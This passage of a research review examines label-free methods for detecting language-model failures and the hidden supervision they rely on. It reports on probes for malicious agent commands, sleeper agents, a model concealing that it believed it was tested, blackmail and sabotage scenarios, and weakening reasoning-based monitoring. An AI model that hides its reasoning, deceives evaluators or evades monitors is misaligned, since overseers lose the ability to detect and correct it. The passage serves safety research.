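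Oliver and colleagues also tested a network first trained on ImageNet, a different labelled dataset. After fine-tuning on the same 4,000 labelled photographs, its error rate was 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for the best semi-supervised method. When they removed the 252 ImageNet categories most similar to those in CIFAR-10, the error rate was still lower, at 12.91%. Earlier training with labels therefore helped about as much as the unlabelled photographs, and anyone who ignored it when comparing methods would have attributed the improvement to the wrong source.

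### Tuning with labels that a real user would lack

In the usual test of semi-supervised learning, researchers take a fully labelled dataset and hide most of the training labels. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, many papers kept 1,000 labels for training but about 7,000 for choosing settings. Oliver and colleagues point out that anyone who really had those 7,000 labels would train on them.

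*Mean teachers are better role models* (2017), which introduced one of the methods, acknowledges that a real user wouldn't have a large labelled validation set and describes using one as common practice in research.

A realistic validation set would often be too small to show which method is best. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the accuracy measured on n examples is within p of the true accuracy with probability at least

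1 − 2e^(−2np²).

Estimating a method's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 validation images. Many of the differences between the methods were around one point or less. Choosing between two methods requires only the difference between their scores, which is less noisy when both are tested on the same images. Even so, Oliver and colleagues found that with 100 validation images, a tenth the size of the training set, the noise was larger than the differences.

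Perez and colleagues found a similar problem in few-shot learning, where a language model is given only a handful of labelled examples. They gave nine models five examples of each factual relation, such as people's birthplaces, and had about 12 candidate prompts per relation. They then compared the prompt that did best on held-out labels with prompts chosen by two rules that used only the five examples. Leave-one-out cross-validation scores a prompt by how well the model predicts each example's label from the other four examples. The other rule scores it by how well the model predicts each label from the earlier examples.

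The prompts chosen with five examples were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. Cross-validation found the best prompt for GPT-3, the largest model, 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Tests on the smaller models with up to 40 examples showed no clear improvement.

The cross-validation score is calculated the same way as mutual predictability in ICM, but with correct labels. Even so, it was a poor guide to which prompt would work. This result doesn't apply directly to ICM, which uses the score to choose labels rather than prompts and has many more examples. But it suggests caution about using mutual predictability to choose the wording of an ICM task.

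Perez and colleagues recommend that papers list every prompt and setting considered, and count every labelled example that influenced any decision. They also advise against reusing settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark, because the old labels indirectly influence the new result. *Mean teachers are better role models*, by contrast, describes such reuse as a way to reduce overfitting to the validation labels. Reusing settings reduces new overfitting, but the method still relies on the old labels.

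### What has changed since

Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* that semi-supervised learning still has no standard way of choosing settings without labels. They score each setting on seven measures that need no labels, such as how clearly a model's features form clusters, and choose the setting with the best average rank. They use several measures because earlier work found that no single one was reliable everywhere. With settings chosen this way, fine-tuning a large pre-trained image model on the labelled images alone often did as well as methods that also used unlabelled images.

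*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) takes the same approach with language models. It describes probes that estimate how confident a model should be, for use where difficult labelled examples are unavailable. Its selection rule keeps the settings for which the probe's predictions on easy examples vary the most, since a probe that is always confident can't separate certain cases from doubtful ones. The paper reports that this variance correlates well with performance. Establishing that correlation requires labels. Researchers can do it once on problems with known answers, but anyone who later applies the rule to a new problem has to assume that the correlation holds there.

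In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write entire semi-supervised learning programs. In 8 of 12 settings, the best program an agent wrote beat the best existing method, by as much as 21.8 points. But identifying that program required test labels. When the researchers instead picked the program that scored best on the feedback the agent had used, performance fell by as much as 47%. Using a limited supply of labels to choose a program sometimes helped more than using it to train one.

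Lin and colleagues report the best program's performance separately from what they call selection regret:

selection regret = (score of the best program) − (score of the program actually chosen)

Papers on label-free methods could report the same quantity for layers, prompts and stopping points. Readers could then see how much of the published accuracy to expect without an answer key. Otherwise they might never find out, because, as Canavan and colleagues warn, failures can go unnoticed when there are no correct labels to check against.

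### A checklist from computer vision

Lao argues that computer vision papers should disclose these inputs even when they use no labels. He manually checked all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title at CVPR, a leading conference in the field, from 2020 to 2025 to see whether each method relied on a pre-trained model that the paper did not itself contribute. The share that did rose steadily over the period, and many of them relied on the same few families of models. When many methods start from the same model, a property they share may come from that model rather than from anything the papers introduced.

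Pre-trained image models reflect human choices because people decided what to photograph and which pictures to keep. In an ordinary web search for cups, Lao found that the handles often pointed right. Training methods add further choices, and many teach a model to treat a picture and its mirror image as equivalent, which makes sense for cats but not for road signs.

His checklist has six items, which apply to ICM as follows:

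| Item | Answer for ICM |
|---|---|
| Dependence on pre-training | Complete: Llama 3.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet base models |
| Frozen or adapted | Frozen during the basic search, then fine-tuned on the labels it finds |
| Scope of pre-training data | Unavailable to the researchers for Llama, so they couldn't check directly for overlap with the tests |
| Assumptions in the data | Questions with definite answers; blog pairs with one male and one female author |
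| Invariances (changes that shouldn't affect the result) | None in the visual sense; the nearest equivalent is the rule that reversing a comparison reverses its label |
| Leakage from evaluation data | No validation data used to adjust α; defaults of uncertain origin; grouping from TruthfulQA's answer key |

On the third item, Wen and colleagues offer indirect evidence that Llama hadn't memorised the tests. Without examples, its accuracy was 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K, and the true-or-false format differed from the original. Later work found that a formatting mistake had lowered some of these scores, which weakens the argument.

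The checklist is useful here, but it has no entry for the sentence that names the target. Without that sentence, ICM did no better than chance at choosing between the poems about the sun. The omission is understandable because vision models often have no such sentence. The checklist also has no entry for orientation, which in ICM depends on the words "true" and "false". Its item on leakage covers only tuning and pre-training, so a literal answer could leave out the grouping on TruthfulQA. It also doesn't cover how many versions the researchers tried or who trained the model that judged the results.

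Lao considers the objection that people make choices in every learning system, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is mostly a matter of words. He agrees that all learning requires assumptions, but argues that researchers should therefore state them, because otherwise nobody can tell why a method works or when it will fail. This is persuasive, but it doesn't settle which of the many choices a paper should list. One way to shorten the list is to leave out every choice that someone who didn't know the target would have made in the same way.

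Lao accepts that using human regularities in data is sensible and asks only that papers describe what they rely on. Others might say that only performance matters, but he answers that a good score is hard to apply elsewhere unless people know which assumptions produced it. He also rejects the worry that disclosure would fragment the field, arguing that clearer assumptions would let researchers compare methods built for different conditions on suitable terms.

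For language models, each entry on such a list could include a measurement, such as the number of versions compared or the loss in accuracy when the input is removed. The entry should also record whether a user would have that input on the problem the method is meant for. For example, anyone who can describe the target can write ICM's task sentence, but nobody would have an answer key for grouping the answers to an unsolved question.

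## What the methods can do about failures nobody has labelled

Examples of a failure help people describe what a detector should look for, estimate how common the failure is, choose settings that work, and check whether the detector has succeeded. People have no examples of an unknown failure, so a method that relies on them for several of these tasks should fail unless other inputs can take their place. A broad concept might cover a failure that nobody has thought of, settings chosen on one task might suit another, and labels for easy questions might carry over to hard ones. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test several of these substitutes.

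### When another feature stands out more than truth

For their stress tests, Canavan and colleagues assumed that a researcher has a base model, unlabelled examples of a hard task, and labelled examples of a much easier one, in this case statements about which of two numbers is larger. They tested several label-free methods, namely prompting (with no examples, randomly labelled examples or bootstrapped labels), random probes, CCS and PCA. They also trained a probe on the number statements alone, hoping it would work on the hard task, an approach called easy-to-hard generalisation. As an upper reference point, they used prompts and probes with correct labels for the hard task.

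One dataset presented a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. The researchers gave one of the two, picked at random, a feature unrelated to correctness. When that feature was a statement in the prompt that a professor agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Altered punctuation, such as extra exclamation marks, changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Farquhar and colleagues had seen a similar effect with Alice's opinion but had tested only methods that read activations without labels. The professor's opinion also affected prompting and the probe trained on easy labels.

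The other two datasets used features that were already in the text. LIAR contains political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched political leaning better, except those from some combinations of PCA probes. On Civil Comments, which contains comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

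A model with 8 billion parameters may not know whether many political claims are true, which would explain low accuracy on LIAR. But confidently sorting the claims by politics would be just as misleading to someone who had asked about facts.

These results make it less likely that a well-chosen question can replace examples. Naming the target in plain words in the prompt often wasn't enough. Canavan and colleagues also inferred how salient each feature was from the damage it did, so nobody can yet use salience to predict which feature a method will pick up on new data. Unknown failures are harder still, because people can't name them in a prompt and don't know which rival features to remove.

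### When failures are rare

A detector for rare failures usually has to learn from data with few or no examples of them. CCS and PCA should work less well when the data are this unbalanced, because mean normalisation then removes some of the information about truth. Canavan and colleagues tested this by varying the share of correct solutions in a GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%.

Compared with training on a balanced set, CCS and PCA did about as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions, and much worse, as expected, when trained only on correct ones. It isn't clear why the results differ. The damage from training only on incorrect solutions may be small partly because normalisation hardly affects rankings, and the researchers measured only how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. If some wrong solutions look more clearly wrong in the activations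 than others, a probe can learn a useful direction from wrong solutions alone. Using that probe as an alarm would still require choosing a cut-off, which a ranking score doesn't test.

The more realistic test used 3,438 sequences of ten computer commands from AI agents working on 157 administrative tasks. About two-thirds were harmless, and in the rest the agent was also pursuing a harmful goal. The prompt asked whether the commands looked suspicious, so the right answer for every harmless sequence was "no". A training set of harmless sequences therefore resembles the set of incorrect solutions. CCS and PCA had worked on that set, but here only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75 when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were harmless.

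In a post about the experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that performance was already low with balanced data, partly because features such as length stood out. Harmless and malicious sequences had similar lengths on average, so a probe that sorted by length would barely separate them. The data could also have made the task easier, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the harmless sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method might therefore score above chance by recognising the weaker model's commands.

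The easy-to-hard probe didn't use the command data for training, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS achieved 0.75 with balanced data. The probe had learned from comparisons of numbers and had never received a labelled command, so the larger model's result is good evidence that it can detect unseen instances of a known failure. The prompt described that failure and listed warning signs.

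An AUROC of 0.87 is also far too low for a usable alarm. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, this probe would catch about 23% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one sequence in every thousand were malicious, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 23 attacks it caught.

### Questions with no definite answer

A good method should give a score near the middle when a question has no answer that a model could know. To test whether the methods do this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about how the law or society ought to be. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the claims so that none could be objectively right or wrong, and ran the methods on the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

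Their measure, relative confidence, compares the spread of scores on mathematics with the spread on the whole mixture. With M for the mathematics scores and P for the political ones,

relative confidence = ½ Var(M) / [½ Var(M) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of M − mean of P)²].

In this invented example, half the mathematics solutions score +3 and half −3, so Var(M) is 9.

| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence | Interpretation |
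|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% | Confident on mathematics, undecided on politics |
| Half +3, half −3 | 50% | Equally confident on both |
| All +6 | 33% | Mostly separates politics from mathematics |

No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. CCS mainly separated the two sources of text. Bootstrapping classified all the liberal claims as correct and the conservative ones as wrong. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with politics is unrealistic and that the sharp difference between the two sources caused part of the problem. That difference explains the failure of CCS better than that of bootstrapping, which favoured one political side on questions that have no factual answer.

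The engineer who leaves newsletters out of her spam data avoids this problem, but only because she knows which messages people disagree about. For an unfamiliar kind of behaviour, nobody has yet worked out which cases are harmful, harmless or open to dispute. A score isn't enough to settle that, and the scores in this experiment didn't even show which questions were open.

### Two proposed remedies

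As one remedy, Canavan and colleagues tried an ensemble, which adds up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions in the hope that some of them track the truth. In the label-free version, each new probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half the training examples, and −1 if it doesn't. This flips mirror-image probes so that they don't cancel out, but it also makes the ensemble follow whatever most of the probes have in common. If most of them respond to political leaning, adding them together makes the ensemble better at detecting political leaning.

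The other remedy was to add labelled easy examples to a label-free method. In one version, a probe minimises the CCS loss on the hard examples and an ordinary supervised loss on the number statements at the same time. Another version uses the number statements to weight an ensemble:

weight of a probe ∝ e^((AUROC on easy examples − 0.5) / 0.1)

A probe with an easy-task AUROC of 0.9 then gets e² (about 7.4) times the weight of one with 0.7. The unlabelled data are meant to supply features that matter in the hard task, and the easy labels are meant to eliminate those unrelated to truth.

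Ensembles of PCA directions avoided the political feature on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments, and neither remedy was reliable across all the datasets. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, a PCA ensemble weighted by easy examples ranked the mathematics solutions poorly. Other researchers had proposed normalising clusters of activations separately as a fix for distracting features, but this made no appreciable difference when the professor's opinion was present.

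Easy labels can eliminate a rival feature only if that feature disagrees with truth on the easy examples. A probe for "what an educated person would say" would be right about nearly every pair of numbers, so labels on those pairs would give it a high weight. But it would be wrong on the hard questions that educated people get wrong. More easy examples would help only if somebody chose ones where educated opinion is mistaken, which requires already knowing of such cases.

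Canavan and colleagues suggest using a prompted model's rough guesses to rebalance a one-sided training set, but they didn't test this. They point out that salient features and undecidable questions could distort those guesses too. They also didn't test fine-tuning or methods in which a weak model supervises a stronger one.

### Labels from easier tasks and weaker models

Easy-to-hard training is openly supervised. Its users need to be able to answer the easy questions, and they rely on the model representing the answers to the hard ones in the same way. Canavan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bao and others in which truth probes trained on simple statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. Canavan's team got mixed results of its own in 2026. Commenting on an earlier post by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, a member of the team wrote that training on easy examples doesn't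 work that well in practice when they differ enough from the hard ones. On the command sequences, the same easy labels produced a fairly good probe with one model and a poor one with another, and nobody could have told which probe was better without labelled attacks.

Weak-to-strong training uses labels for the hard task itself, but takes them from a weaker model that makes many mistakes. The weak model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

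PGR = (trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. The PGR is then (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, one of them label-free. The best of the four recovered 0.23 of the performance gap on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97. One of their methods, which recovered 0.93, included a CCS probe. The agents oriented the probe by choosing the side that agreed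 with most of the weak model's labels.

The agents' methods didn't train on correct labels, and the researchers removed those labels from the agents' workspace. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR calculated from the hidden labels, so correct answers guided the whole search. The earlier calculation for choosing among 576 probes doesn't limit how much supervision these scores could provide, because each score also influenced what the agents tried next. The agents also spent far more time on the problem than the two researchers did, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the scores.

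The results only partly carried over to other settings. After some retuning, the agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. When the researchers tried another leading idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, the score improved by 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too crude, so this result isn't evidence that the idea can't work. But it does show that a method's score on one task doesn't reliably predict its score on another.

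Weak-to-strong training also has to start from a supervisor that is better than chance. Wen and his co-authors picked their two models partly because the small one was better than chance on all the tasks. A person who sometimes misjudges a chat reply is still better than chance. But nobody can check this for a failure that has no name, and a supervisor who consistently mistakes the failure for good behaviour would be worse than chance.

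### How far a known concept can stretch

A good deal of evidence shows that people can reduce or detect failures in situations they haven't labelled. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, the agents received a definition and tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from them. The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over to larger models and, in nearly every case, to conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure.

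This generalisation came from training against more than one benchmark. The set for jailbreaks, for example, used three kinds of attack, so a method couldn't do well by blocking only one. People chose that variety, which is substantial supervision. Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that such audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that the researchers didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study supports the claim that people can prevent unseen instances of a failure once they have defined it and can measure it in several ways.

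A label-free method may also apply a concept to cases that people can't judge. ICM predicted the gender of bloggers much better than human readers did, so a similar method might detect a harmful plan that reviewers would pass. This is the best argument for these methods. But the failure would be unseen only because nobody could label that particular plan. Somebody would still have asked about harm, and the model would need to have learned a concept of harm that fits. That second condition failed in the sun-poem test by Wen and colleagues.

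The sleeper-agent probe generalised further, since a question about helpfulness was enough to find a behaviour that the question didn't describe. This suggests looking for unknown failures with a question so general that it covers almost any failure. "Would the developers object to this if they understood it?" covers deception, sabotage and presumably many things that nobody has listed. But a broad question applies to more borderline cases, and the label-free methods were overconfident about questions with no definite answer. It also makes it easier for a method to find a rival feature instead, such as whether the text sounds hostile. Sleeper agents were an easy case in this respect, because their training had made the bad behaviour stand out.

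Audits come closest to the second sense of an unseen failure. In blind audits, investigators have identified planted behaviours without being told what they were. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents can do this even without the misaligned model's training data. The researchers also used their tool, which turns activations into written descriptions, to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody had planted that behaviour, so it is a better example of discovery in a real model. But researchers already knew that a model might recognise a test, and could see why the descriptions mattered.

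Training a model to have good character is another approach, because a well-behaved model might avoid failures its developers never considered. In tests on older Claude models, training on advice about ethical dilemmas reduced blackmail and sabotage in scenarios that looked quite different. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, later wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment from inside Anthropic, without experimental numbers to compare with the earlier results. The two are compatible, since only some of the training data in the earlier tests carried over to new scenarios, but the audits that showed which data did so covered only known failures.

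### Silent failure

Suppose a label-free method sorts 100 political statements. Half of them are true and half of them are left-wing, and the two properties are unrelated. One classifier sorts the statements by truth and another by politics. Each marks 50 statements as true, gives opposite answers to the "yes" and "no" versions of every question, and is highly confident. The second classifier is right about only 50 statements, but this can't be detected from its consistency, confidence or balance of answers. If politics is the more salient feature, the second classifier's answers may even be easier to predict from one another than the first's.

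Anyone with labels for some of these statements could spot the problem at once. Canavan and colleagues warn that such labels don't exist where label-free methods have most to offer, such as in detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A method might do well on GSM8K but fail at this task, and the failure could go unnoticed until it had catastrophic consequences. The same difficulty arises within a single run. Shrivastava and colleagues could see that ICM's labels had collapsed only because they had the answer key.

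People can still check a sample by hand, but when failures are rare, they have to read many outputs before a clean sample is strong evidence that the alarm works. If one output in a thousand is a failure and the alarm misses them all, a sample of 300 outputs that it passed has a 26% chance of including a failure. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 outputs. If reviewers recognise only one failure in ten because they don't know what to look for, they have to read about 30,000 to have the same chance of finding one.

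Reading a model's written reasoning is another check that needs no labels, and it may reveal an aim that the output hides. Lindsey reports that this check is becoming less dependable because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to monitoring activations. But researchers have often relied on written reasoning to confirm what an activation probe has found, so as written reasoning becomes less dependable, activation monitoring also becomes harder to check.

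Canavan and colleagues recommend testing label-free methods on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in the intended use and for which researchers have the answers. In the discussion of the earlier post, a commenter worried that developers would add just enough training data to pass the current tests. The team replied that a method would be worth using for some purposes if it solved 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people. Tests from outsiders make it harder for developers to tune a method to its own evaluation, and they add difficulties the developers hadn't considered. But they can't include a difficulty nobody has thought of, and Canavan and colleagues say the same of their own datasets.
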